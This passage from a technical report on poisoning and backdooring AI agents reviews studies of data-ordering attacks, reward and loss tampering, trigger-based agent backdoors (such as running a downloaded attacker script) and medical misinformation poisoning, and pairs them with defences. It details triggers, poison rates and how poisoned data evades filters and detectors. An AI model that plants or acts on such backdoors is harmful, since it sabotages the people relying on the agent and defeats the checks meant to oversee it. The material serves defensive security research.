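*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to turn this into an attack. The attacker ranks examples by how badly a model predicts them, then feeds them to training in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. The attacker can rearrange whole batches or regroup individual examples into different batches. The table gives test accuracy, with the range over four harmful orders. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and AG News is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

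| Dataset | Normal shuffling | Whole batches rearranged | Individual examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column overstates how well the image models did, because their best results came in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data. In nearly all later epochs they did no better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches of news articles had almost no effect on the text model. That model was tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how a large language model would respond.

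An attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the training data. The attacker computes the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, then fills part of a batch with ordinary images whose combined gradient is close to it. The trigger never enters the training data. With a trigger that altered 30% of the image and batches of 32, the network gave the attacker's label to 91.0% of triggered test images when the attacker could read the model, and to 56.3% when the attacker had to rely on a substitute model. With batches of 128, the figures were 69.5% and 68.1%. Shumailov and colleagues' summary compares 91% with 68%, but those numbers come from different batch sizes. Results also varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. A second trigger, a pattern of white lines that altered as much of the image, worked in only 33.9% of cases at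 best. Adding triggered images to the data in the usual way worked in more than 99% of cases.

They call the attacker with the substitute model "black-box" because he has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. But he decides what goes into every batch, which no outside contributor can do. They list several places where his code could run, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the software that fetches data ahead of time. For the file agent, someone who runs the storage service could be in this position without permission to open the model.

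In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a white-box attacker, such as an insider or a compromised training service, who tries to make many of a network's rectified linear units (ReLUs) output only zero. A ReLU, a common network component, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If its input is negative for every example, it always outputs zero and no gradient passes through it, so it may never recover.

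In the ordering version of the attack, the attacker builds a short sequence of genuine images to put at the start of training. For each position, he tries every unused image from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the one that leaves the lowest total weight in the chosen layer. Li and colleagues tested this with a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.93% with clean training and 95.04% when the attacker had ordered 100 images.

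The effect is small and may be partly chance. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, and ordering 50 images did less damage (0.26 points) than ordering 20 (0.54 points). The search also takes a lot of computation. If the attacker replays the whole sequence for each candidate, as their procedure specifies, choosing 100 images takes about 25 million single-image updates, while five epochs of normal training process 300,000 images. Repeating this search on a model with billions of weights would take far more computation.

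The other two attacks add synthetic images and work even if the developer shuffles the data. The attacker first damages a copy of the network, either by choosing the order of its training data or by rearranging its weights. The attacker then records the damaged network's gradient for one digit and uses gradient matching to create images that reproduce it. Adding 200 such images, about 0.33% of the original data, left accuracy at about 86–88% after five epochs in most conditions, compared with about 96% for clean training.

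The effect varied with the label on the added images. Images labelled 9 did almost no harm in one version of the attack, and in the other their effect had largely disappeared by the end. With images labelled 6, accuracy in the second version recovered to about 94–95% in the final epoch. Adding 2,000 images spread over all ten labels, ten times as much poison, caused an early loss, but the network still recovered in both versions. A lasting loss of nine or ten points could reflect a general decline, but a network that misread one digit every time and handled the other nine normally would lose roughly as much, and overall accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

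Li and colleagues did not test larger networks or longer training. They suggest auditing the order of examples, monitoring how many units are active and screening for poison, but they did not test these defences. Many language models use other components instead of the plain ReLU, and it is unknown whether the attacks would harm those models.

Evidence from a larger language model suggests that controlling the order of training data may add little to an ordinary backdoor attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 250-document figure, varied where the poison fell during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, which is roughly what an outsider gets whenever the developer shuffles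 it. Further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced attack success to almost zero. The backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues tested survived clean training, but on at most a twentieth as many examples.

A hash of the dataset does not reveal a change of order, since every file remains the same. Counting how often each example appears doesn't help either if the attacker uses each one exactly once. The company can instead generate the order from a recorded random seed, log the identifiers of the examples in every batch, and compare the log with the order the seed should have produced. Someone outside the training team should choose the seed, because an attacker who chose it could try many and keep one that suited the attack. The company also has to record the log at the point where data enter the model, or code on the disk could change the order afterward.

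### Altered rewards and altered losses

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can leave the tasks alone and change the scores. The agent learns to prefer the action with the highest total of immediate and later reward, which for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

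Suppose the file agent earns 10 points for finishing a tidying task, and emptying the backup folder ends the run. A bonus of 3 points for emptying the folder whenever the trigger appears would not teach the agent to empty it, because finishing the task still earns more. A bonus of 50 would probably work but would stand out in the reward log. A fixed bonus that works for one task may fail in another with larger later rewards.

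*SleeperNets* (2024) describes an attack that avoids this problem. The attacker intercepts the record of a training run before the agent learns from it, adds the trigger to some observations and changes the rewards at those steps. Each new reward is calculated from the rewards recorded later in the same run, so that the attacker's chosen action has the highest total reward regardless of the task's original rewards. The attacker needs access to the recorded runs and their rewards, which a compromised training service would have, but not to the agent's own estimates of future rewards.

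When no trigger was present, agents poisoned in this way earned between 94.1% and 100% of an unpoisoned agent's reward in simulations of car racing and merging onto a motorway. A developer who watched only the average reward would see little wrong. But these agents were small control programs, so the results are stronger evidence that the method can work than of how much risk it poses to an agent built on a language model.

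For the file agent, the most exposed parts are the program that scores each run and the file that carries its scores to the training software. The company can keep the original traces, rescore a random sample with a trusted copy of the program on a separate machine, and compare the results with the rewards that training used. This would reveal scores that someone changed after the run, but not a fault in the trusted copy.

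Someone who can edit the training code can also change the loss function. Normal training lowers the loss on every example. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, a 2026 paper on extracting private data, the altered code lowers it on ordinary examples but raises it on a few false ones. Suppose the training data contain an employee's social security number. The attacker adds records that begin with the same text as the real one but contain slightly wrong numbers, and training pushes the model away from those numbers. The attacker aims to make the model reveal the real number, which is data theft rather than degradation.

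The same kind of change could damage an agent. If someone reversed the loss on traces in which the file agent asks before deleting anything, training would make it less likely to ask. A reviewer who read every trace in the dataset would still see only good behaviour. The only evidence would be in the code, so the company needs to have a second person approve changes to the loss calculation and to record the exact code version used for each training run.

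### Seeing the filters and the tests

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include the rules for checking data and models, and the results of those checks, among the things a developer has to protect. A report on where the file agent fails helps engineers fix it, but an attacker can also use it to find where another fault would go unnoticed. If he knows that the release test consists of 300 requests, he can choose a trigger that appears in none of them.

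How much this knowledge helps depends on the filter. It made little difference to the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' study, and most of Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned traces passed the guard models without it. It might help an insider more with the optimised text in *Winter Soldier*. A quality classifier caught all of that text, but Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make it look natural, and they expect that further work could make such poison harder to spot. An attacker who could run the company's classifier could test whether his text passed before submitting it.

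Write access to the checks is more dangerous than read access. An engineer who can edit the results could hide a failed test, or report a false weakness so that his colleagues add the data he wants. The company can reduce both risks by giving some of its tests to people who do not work on training and letting them run the tests on their own copy of the finished agent.

### The ByteDance case

One public case shows that insiders do interfere with training. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The interference is not known to have involved poisoned data.

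Claims had spread online that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over $10 million. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. It also said that the intern had worked in its commercial technology team, not in its AI Lab, and that his actions had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, and its statement did not explain what the intern had changed. So we can't tell from this case whether he altered data, code or weights, or how well any of the attacks in this section would work in practice. But ByteDance did confirm that an intern had enough access to disrupt a training project, which is useful for defenders to know.

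### How much the access matters

Most research on attacks against agents assumes far less access than white-box access to training. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, and 77 of those papers stated what access the attacker had to the model. Of the 77, 51.9% assumed the attacker could only send queries, 27.3% assumed no access to the model, 15.6% (12 papers) assumed white-box access, and 5.2% assumed partial knowledge.

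These figures count papers, not attacks, so the low share of white-box papers doesn't mean that insiders are a small risk. Shahriar and colleagues point out that black-box attacks are also easier to study, because they need no weights or training pipeline. The survey covers many attacks on finished agents too, such as malicious instructions in web pages, for which access to training is irrelevant.

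The survey also found that 18 of the 86 papers (20.9%) require access to training or to gradients. Only 12 assume white-box access, so at least six papers require access to training or gradients but either describe the attacker's knowledge as more limited or do not state it. This fits the attacks described above, in which an attacker who controlled the order of the data needed no access to the model.

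White-box access may add little to an ordinary backdoor attack, since the attacker who supplied traces in Boisvert and colleagues' tests succeeded almost every time without seeing the weights. The access is more useful for avoiding detection, because an insider can leave the data looking clean, or even unchanged, and put the fault in the order of the data, the rewards or the code.

A company that has done nothing yet should therefore still start by screening the customer files and purchased traces. It also has to limit what each person and program can change, because screening will not protect it against its own staff or its training service. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that training normally needs only to read its dataset, so the company can remove the training job's permission to write to it. It can do the same for the software that checks the data. The training job does have to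 write the weights, so the company should keep the logs of data order, rewards and code versions on a system that neither the job nor the people who run it can edit.

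## Telling active from passive degradation

A vendor who sells the company poisoned traces may never be able to send the finished file agent a request, so he would need a trigger that reaches the agent without him. An employee who uses the agent every day can type the trigger. The company has to prepare for both cases, because they differ in which inputs the company can control and how often the fault will appear.

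### The BadAgent experiments

Wang and colleagues named the two kinds of attack in *BadAgent*. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's instructions, so he needs access to an agent that someone else may be running. In a passive attack, he lacks that access and hides the trigger in the agent's environment, for example on a web page. The agent takes the harmful action when it comes across the trigger during a user's ordinary task.

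Both attacks rely on poisoned weights that the attacker releases and that victims either use as they are or fine-tune further. Producing these weights takes little compute. On one consumer graphics card, it took two to five hours for the models with 6 and 7 billion parameters and six to eight hours for the one with 13 billion.

The command-line agents described in the first section were the active case, and two web tasks were the passive ones. In web navigation, the agent chose what to click next on a page. The trigger was a button in the page's code that human visitors could not see. The button did nothing, so the page stayed the same and the agent kept clicking it. In web shopping, the trigger was a product in the search results. The agent bought it and abandoned the customer's request.

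The table gives the range over three models and two fine-tuning methods.

| Task | Kind of attack | Attack success with the trigger | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Active | 85.0–100% | 0% |
| Web navigation | Passive | 91.4–100% | 0% |
| Web shopping | Passive | 94.4–100% | 0% |

An attacker who couldn't reach the agent did about as well as one who could. The figures don't show that passive triggers are easier to learn, because each task had only one kind of trigger. The poisoned models' clean performance on the web tasks was also mostly close to the unpoisoned models', but the tests were small. Every clean score for web navigation is a multiple of one thirteenth, which suggests the test had about thirteen steps, so a single step could change the score by almost eight percentage points.

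Wang and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data to get these results. They also tried smaller shares on one model, ChatGLM3-6B, and labelled the settings 100%, 60% and 20%. The figures for "100%" are identical to those from the main experiments, so the labels may refer to shares of the poisoned half, which would make the lowest setting 10% of all the fine-tuning data.

With the AdaLoRA fine-tuning method, the backdoor's success rate on the command-line task fell from 85% to 70% and then to 35% as the share of poisoned data shrank. It fell from 100% to 86.1% on shopping and from 100% to 91.2% on web navigation. With QLoRA, it never dropped below 97.2% on any task. A developer therefore cannot infer a backdoor's strength from the share of poisoned data alone, even for the same model and data.

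Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the downloaded model on clean traces, as a cautious buyer might. They used 30% of the original dataset, none of it from the poisoned part, and tried retraining both the layers the attacker had changed and different ones. Attack success stayed between 90% and 100% in every case, and no average moved by more than 1.7 points. The clean traces did not contain the trigger, so training on them did little to change what the agent does when the trigger appears.

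ChatGLM3-6B and the two AgentLM models, which build on Meta's Llama 2, date from 2023, and current agents are far more capable. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can plant both kinds of fault, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often such attacks would succeed on an agent that a company would deploy now.

### Other meanings of the same words

Two older fields use "active" and "passive" differently, which can mislead someone who searches the literature.

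In work on spam filters, "active" and "passive" describe whether the attacker gets feedback. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts two attacks that Graham-Cumming presented at a conference in 2004. In the passive attack, the spammer added random words to his messages and never learned whether they arrived. Only 0.04% of them got through. In the active attack, the spammer sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a remote image that loaded when the user opened it. He learned from the image requests which messages had arrived, and used those messages to train a second filter, which he then used to find a small set of words that could get spam through. Blocking remote images ended the feedback and the attack.

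Lowd and Meek used "active" and "passive" in the same way and had more success without feedback. Their passive attacker got half of the blocked spam past either of two kinds of filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

The spam researchers' meaning can reverse the labels in *BadAgent*. An attacker who hides a trigger in a web page and watches his server to see whether an agent follows it would be active in their sense but passive in *BadAgent*'s. One who types a trigger into the file agent but never sees the result would be passive in their sense and active in *BadAgent*'s.

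In federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, "active" and "passive" describe whether the attacker changes anything. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) considers an attacker who wants to know whether another party trained on a particular record. A passive attacker only observes the model, while an active one submits an update that makes the shared model worse on that record. If another party holds the record, their next round of training reduces the error again, and the attacker can see this.

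Bai et al. (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, make the same distinction and note that passive attacks are hard to detect because they do not affect the model's training. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) adds that active attacks may corrupt a system until it no longer works properly. By this definition, all data poisoning is active, since it alters what the model learns from. A paper about a "passive white-box attack" may therefore concern someone who reads a model's weights to steal private information, which does not make the agent less reliable.

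### Four cases at run time

For someone who protects an agent, the useful question is what has to happen while the agent runs before the fault appears.

| What has to happen | Kind of degradation | Example for the file agent | What the company can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker enters the trigger | Active | He has an account and types the phrase in a request | Who may send requests |
| The attacker plants the trigger where the agent will read it | Passive | He sends the company a file with the phrase in its name | Which outside content the agent reads |
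| The trigger arises by itself | Passive | An employee asks about a folder whose normal name contains the trigger | What the agent may do, since the request is legitimate |
| Nothing, because the fault needs no trigger | Passive | The agent miscounts files in every folder | Whether the agent goes into use at all |

Wang and colleagues use "passive" only for the second case. This report also uses it for the third and fourth, though other writers may not. The three are grouped together because the attacker never needs an account, whereas in the first case the company can stop him by closing his. The next section deals with faults that have no trigger.

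Whether degradation is active or passive depends on the particular run as well as on the weights. If the trigger is a short phrase, the same backdoor could empty the backup folder when the attacker types the phrase, when the agent reads it in a customer's file, or when an employee happens to write it. An attacker who wants to control the timing will choose a phrase that nobody else would write, while one who can't reach the agent may prefer a common phrase.

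The person who triggers a fault may not be the one who planted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical attack in which somebody else writes the email that activates the fault, perhaps long after the original attacker has gone. If someone who had no part in the poisoning learned the file agent's trigger and typed it in, the company would need the same controls as for active degradation.

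The same paper lists triggers that are not fixed strings, including a date, signs that the agent has been deployed, the language or organisation it works in, a particular tool or set of permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Many of these can occur without anyone deliberately causing them, and a search for suspicious text would not find them. The paper found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of an incident that progressed all the way from a dormant fault to coordinated destruction by many agents. The evidence on how these triggers behave comes from experiments.

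### Triggers that customers supply

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by where the trigger is and whether the final result changes. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. In an observation attack, it is in something the environment returns, such as search results. In a thought attack, the agent still gives a correct final answer but reaches it by a route the attacker chose.

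The query and observation attacks were tested on a shopping agent built from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the query attack, the trigger was a request for sneakers, which made the poisoned agent search for only one brand. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally, but if that brand appeared in the results, it bought one of the brand's products without considering alternatives. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned traces. The clean data included about 350 shopping traces, along with traces for five other tasks.

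| Poisoned traces | Share of the shopping data | Query attack success | Observation attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The agent learned the trigger in the request more easily than the one in the search results. The 9% in the top row comes from an agent with no poison, which sometimes bought the brand because it was a reasonable choice. The shop therefore couldn't tell from one such purchase whether an agent was poisoned. It would have to compare how often that agent and a clean agent bought the brand.

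The query attack in this example isn't active, because customers ask for the sneakers, not the attacker. Yang and colleagues point out that a backdoor triggered by a common phrase can do widespread harm, because ordinary users set it off without knowing. To tell which case it is dealing with, the company therefore has to find out who put the trigger in the trace and why, as well as where it appears. The observation attack, for example, belongs to the second case if a seller lists products to set off the backdoor, and to the third if the brand was already in the shop.

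These faults also damaged the agent's work in a way that completion rates would not show. With 50 poisoned traces, the query-attacked agent completed 94% of the sneaker requests, while two unpoisoned agents completed 86% and 84%. But its average reward on those requests, which fell when a purchase did not fit the request, was 48.3, compared with 65.4 and 61.8 for the unpoisoned agents. On requests for other goods, its average reward was 60.8, compared with 58.6 and 61.7 for the unpoisoned agents.

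For the thought attack, Yang and colleagues used about 4,000 traces of agents calling online tools, of which 80 concerned translation. Three tools could translate, and the attacker wanted the agent to use a particular one. The experiment varied only which existing traces made up the 80, and at the strongest setting all of them called the attacker's tool. The trained agent then called that tool more often but completed a similar share of tasks to a clean agent. If the attacker ran the tool, he could read the text after a single call.

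A reviewer who checked those 80 traces one at a time would find correct translations by a legitimate tool. The fault shows only in the proportions, so the company needs to count how often each tool and outside address appears for each type of task, and investigate when one dominates.

Yang and colleagues also tried to detect the first two attacks with DAN, a method that compares the model's internal activity with its activity on clean examples. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean examples, DAN missed 95–96% of the query attack's examples and all of the observation attack's. When they supplied the round in which the trigger appeared, which no real defender would know, it missed 83–91% of the query attack's examples and still missed all of the observation attack's. They attribute these misses to the length of the agent's reasoning, in which the response to the trigger may be only a short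 phrase.

The size of the shopping dataset also matters for the clean fine-tuning test in *BadAgent*, which drew on the same collection of traces. Thirty per cent of about 350 traces is only around a hundred. The test shows that a little clean training did not remove the backdoor, but not whether much more would.

### An ordinary file path against a planted string

Both of these studies poisoned fine-tuning data, which an outsider may find hard to reach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoning only the pretraining text could still make an agent run a harmful command after all later training. They compared a trigger that the attacker plants with one that arises by itself.

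The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The attacker could add documents amounting to at most 0.1% of the tokens, and knew nothing about the model, the rest of the data or the later training. The harmful action was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace that script at any time, and so can decide what it does long after training ends.

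The planted trigger was a short run of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put on a web page or in a message that the agent reads. The other trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths exist on that company's machines, so its employees would supply the trigger during their normal work.

Post-training used only clean data, starting with supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, about half of them for command-line work. It continued with training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. Hu and colleagues repeated the process three times for each poisoned setting.

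They gave each model about 1,000 requests and drew 32 replies to each. For their main measure, they count an attack as successful on a request if at least one of the 32 replies contains the harmful command. They argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The share of individual replies that contain the command is much lower, and is a better guide to what happens in a single run. The table gives both measures, averaged over the three repetitions.

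| Model size | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, per reply | Planted string, at least 1 of 32 | Planted string, per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the largest model, the file path was about nine times as effective as the planted string by the first measure and 28 times by the second. The planted string produced the command in 1.8% of replies overall, but it was fairly strong on a few requests and had no observed effect on most. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk, about 44% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 replies. Only 10.5% did, and those requests produced it in about 17% of replies on average.

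Success rose with model size for both triggers but varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the first measure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in random seed. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a reasonable concern, but nobody has tested the trend above 4 billion parameters, which is small for a current agent.

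They also compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which an agent encountered the trigger and gave the harmful command. The other, which produced all the figures above, consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as a fact. In the 4-billion model, the imitated conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the planted string. A filter that looks for fake agent transcripts in web text would thus catch the weaker version.

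#### What sets off the file-path backdoor

The two triggers in the table are hard to compare directly because Hu and colleagues tested them on different kinds of request. The planted string came with unrelated tasks, such as checking whether some files had changed. The file paths came in requests to set up a machine or a service, sometimes with a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a much more natural reply to a setup request, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in tasks.

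It is also unclear how much the path itself contributed. The poison is certainly responsible, because unpoisoned models never produced the harmful command in reply to any of these requests. But the study reports no test of poisoned models on similar setup requests with other paths, and the setup requests could be acting as triggers on their own. Hu and colleagues left out requests to download or install things when they chose tasks for the planted string, because those requests might do the same.

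After supervised fine-tuning, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded for 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of requests with paths the model had never seen. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds to the general pattern of such paths. The result would also fit a backdoor that responds to setup requests whatever the path. That would be worse for defenders, because requests at many more companies would trigger it.

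The way the planted string reached the agent made little difference. In the main test, the string was in a short extract from a message or log after the task, which stood in for text the agent finds while working. In a second test, it was at a random place in the request itself, where an attacker with access might type it. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 10.5% of requests in the first test and 12.5% in the second. This is the closest available comparison between passive and active delivery of the same trigger, but in both tests the string was part of the text of a single request, and the agent did not use a tool to fetch it from a page or file.

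The test also scored the text of the reply without running the command. A judge model examined a sample of the harmful replies and judged that the command would have worked in 98.5% of those for the file path and 93.7% of those for the planted string.

#### What ordinary testing would have found

The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% without poison. After all post-training, they got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time and the exact command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. The post-trained models never gave the harmful command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the planted string was removed from the planted-string tasks, they gave the harmful command in at most 0.06% of replies.

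Testing the model before post-training would have been misleading too. With the file path, the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, and one of the three runs reached only 1.3%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. The base model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands, and the backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught it that format. A company that tests a downloaded base model and finds nothing has to test again after its own training.

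This persistence contrasts with the result from Souly and colleagues, who almost erased a backdoor with 100,000 clean examples. They added their poison during fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues added theirs during pretraining, and the harmful behaviours also differed. The two results do not give companies a number of clean examples they could rely on as safe.

#### Less poison

The attacker needs roughly half a million documents to poison 0.1% of the tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer documents, with one training run for each setting. The table gives the results after all post-training.

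| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least 1 of 32 | Per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Planted string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Planted string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 1.7 billion | Planted string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
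| 0.6 billion | Planted string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The study's summary combines the 92% success rate and the backdoor's survival at 0.0005% in one sentence, but the two results come from different triggers. The 0.0005% result is for the planted string, which produced the command for about 14 requests in 1,000. The file path was far more successful at 0.1%, but its success rate was zero in every run with 2,500 documents or fewer. The 4-billion model had no file-path test between 250 documents and the full amount, so nobody knows where in that range the attack begins to work.

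Single runs are also unreliable. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with 50,000 documents than its average of 4.0% at the full rate, although for the two smaller models, the runs with fewer documents also used less clean text. With 250 documents, the attack achieved nothing on any model or trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. The widely quoted finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor concerned a simpler behaviour and does not carry over to this one.

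They recommend checking each command before it runs, for instance by asking a person to confirm risky operations or allowing only approved commands. This works particularly well against a trigger that arises by itself. Even though the company cannot remove its own name from its file paths, it can stop an agent from running scripts from unknown addresses.

### How often the fault appears

The effect on the agent's overall reliability depends on how many runs contain the trigger. If $p$ is the share of runs that do, then

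$$R = (1-p)\,R_0 + p\,R_1$$

where $R$ is the agent's overall reliability, $R_0$ its reliability in runs without the trigger and $R_1$ its reliability in runs with it. Reliability here means the share of runs in which the agent completes its task and does nothing harmful. The loss compared with a run of clean inputs is $p(R_0 - R_1)$.

Suppose the file agent succeeds in 90% of normal runs and always fails when the trigger appears, so $R_0 = 0.90$ and $R_1 = 0$. If one run in 10,000 contains the trigger,

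$$R = 0.9999 \times 0.90 + 0.0001 \times 0 \approx 0.8999$$

In 100,000 runs, about 10,000 would fail anyway. The trigger would appear in ten, nine of which would otherwise have succeeded. No one would notice nine more failures among 10,000, even if each of the nine had emptied a backup folder. If 5% of runs contain the trigger,

$$R = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.855$$

The company would probably notice this 4.5-point drop, but could easily mistake it for the effect of a harder mix of tasks or a bad software update.

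A backdoor that works only some of the time lowers overall reliability less. Suppose the agent gave the harmful command in 50.9% of triggered runs, as the 4-billion-parameter model did with the file path, and otherwise worked as usual. Then $R_1$ would be $0.491 \times 0.90 \approx 0.44$, and at $p = 5\%$ overall reliability would be about 0.877.

The measured loss also depends on how the company defines a reliable run. In a thought attack, the agent completes its task whether or not the trigger is present. If the company judges reliability only by whether the final answer is correct, $R_1$ is as high as $R_0$, and the formula shows no loss however often the trigger appears.

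The four cases differ mainly in who or what determines $p$. In active degradation, the attacker controls $p$ and can keep it at zero through months of testing, then use the trigger once, on the day he chooses. With a planted trigger, $p$ depends on how many places the attacker can write to and how often the agent reads them. When the trigger arises by itself, as with the request for sneakers, $p$ depends on the customers and their habits.

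An average over all customers can hide a complete failure for one of them. Suppose 10,000 companies use the file agent equally, and only one has the trigger in its folder names. The developer sees an overall reliability of 0.8999, the same as if one run in 10,000 had failed at random. For that company $p$ is 1, and the agent never works. The developer can find such a fault by calculating reliability separately for each customer, and for each type of task and folder.

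If the fault needs no trigger, $p$ is 1 for everyone, so the first term disappears and $R$ equals $R_1$. The developer then has no unaffected runs to compare with and needs another way to know how well the agent should have worked.

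## Recognising a general loss of quality that has no trigger

Untriggered degradation is a loss of quality that training builds into an agent and that is present in every run, including the developer's own tests. Because the attacker cannot hide the fault until he wants to use it, he has to choose between large damage that the developer will notice and damage so small or narrow that it looks like normal error.

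A large loss of quality is easier to catch. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, such as accuracy. If the file agent's last version completed 90% of its test tasks and the new one completes 60%, the company will not release it. The attacker may also need a lot of poisoned data, for example if he relies on wrong labels. Even if the test catches the damage, he has still done some harm, because the company has already paid for the training.

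A fall in the agent's success rate from 90% to 89% would cause about 1,000 extra failures in 100,000 runs. The company would need many test runs to be sure the fall was real. That much damage might satisfy a competitor, but not someone who wanted to stop the company from using the agent at all.

### A fall everywhere and a fall in one subject

The attacker can also concentrate the damage in one subject. By the reliability formula, the overall loss is the subject's share of all tasks multiplied by the fall in the success rate for that subject. For example, if 2% of the file agent's tasks involve password-protected archives and its success on these falls from 90% to 50%, the overall rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points. An employee who works with such archives all day would find the agent almost useless, but the company would see the problem only if it scored each subject separately.

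Vassilev and colleagues describe a version of this for classifiers, called subpopulation poisoning, which affects every input that shares certain features. The attacker needs to know very little about the model, but needs more poison for larger groups. A rare subject therefore takes little poison to attack, and it is also easy to overlook.

Language models can learn false claims in a similar way. In an article on ScienceAlert, the computer scientist Seyedali Mirjalili gives the example of someone who publishes many web pages claiming that lettuce cures cancer. A model trained on them may repeat the claim when asked about cancer treatment. Mirjalili calls this topic steering and groups it with attacks on a model's overall performance, but the same model might answer every other question correctly. Graf and colleagues used web comments to plant a preference for one company's products, which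 was also a narrow fault without a trigger.

### Medical misinformation in 0.001% of the data

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to make a model less reliable on a medical subject. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used to train language models. They used AI to write false medical articles and added them to the training data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

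Some of the attacks covered 60 medical topics, which the Pile mentions more than 200,000 times each on average. Replacing even half a percent of those mentions would take an attacker considerable effort, so the team also looked for the smallest effective dose, using vaccine misinformation. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, says that more than 10% of the model's answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the training data was false, and more than 7% were still harmful at 0.001%. If the two figures measure the same thing and exclude the errors a clean model would make, a tenth of the false data did well over half of the damage.

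That second condition matters because a clean model also gives some harmful answers. Futurism quotes the team as reporting a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at the lower dose. If this means percentage points, the clean model's rate was a little over 2% and the poison roughly tripled it. If it means a relative increase, the clean rate was almost 7% and the poison made little difference. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) repeat the 4.8% in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* without specifying which kind of increase it is.

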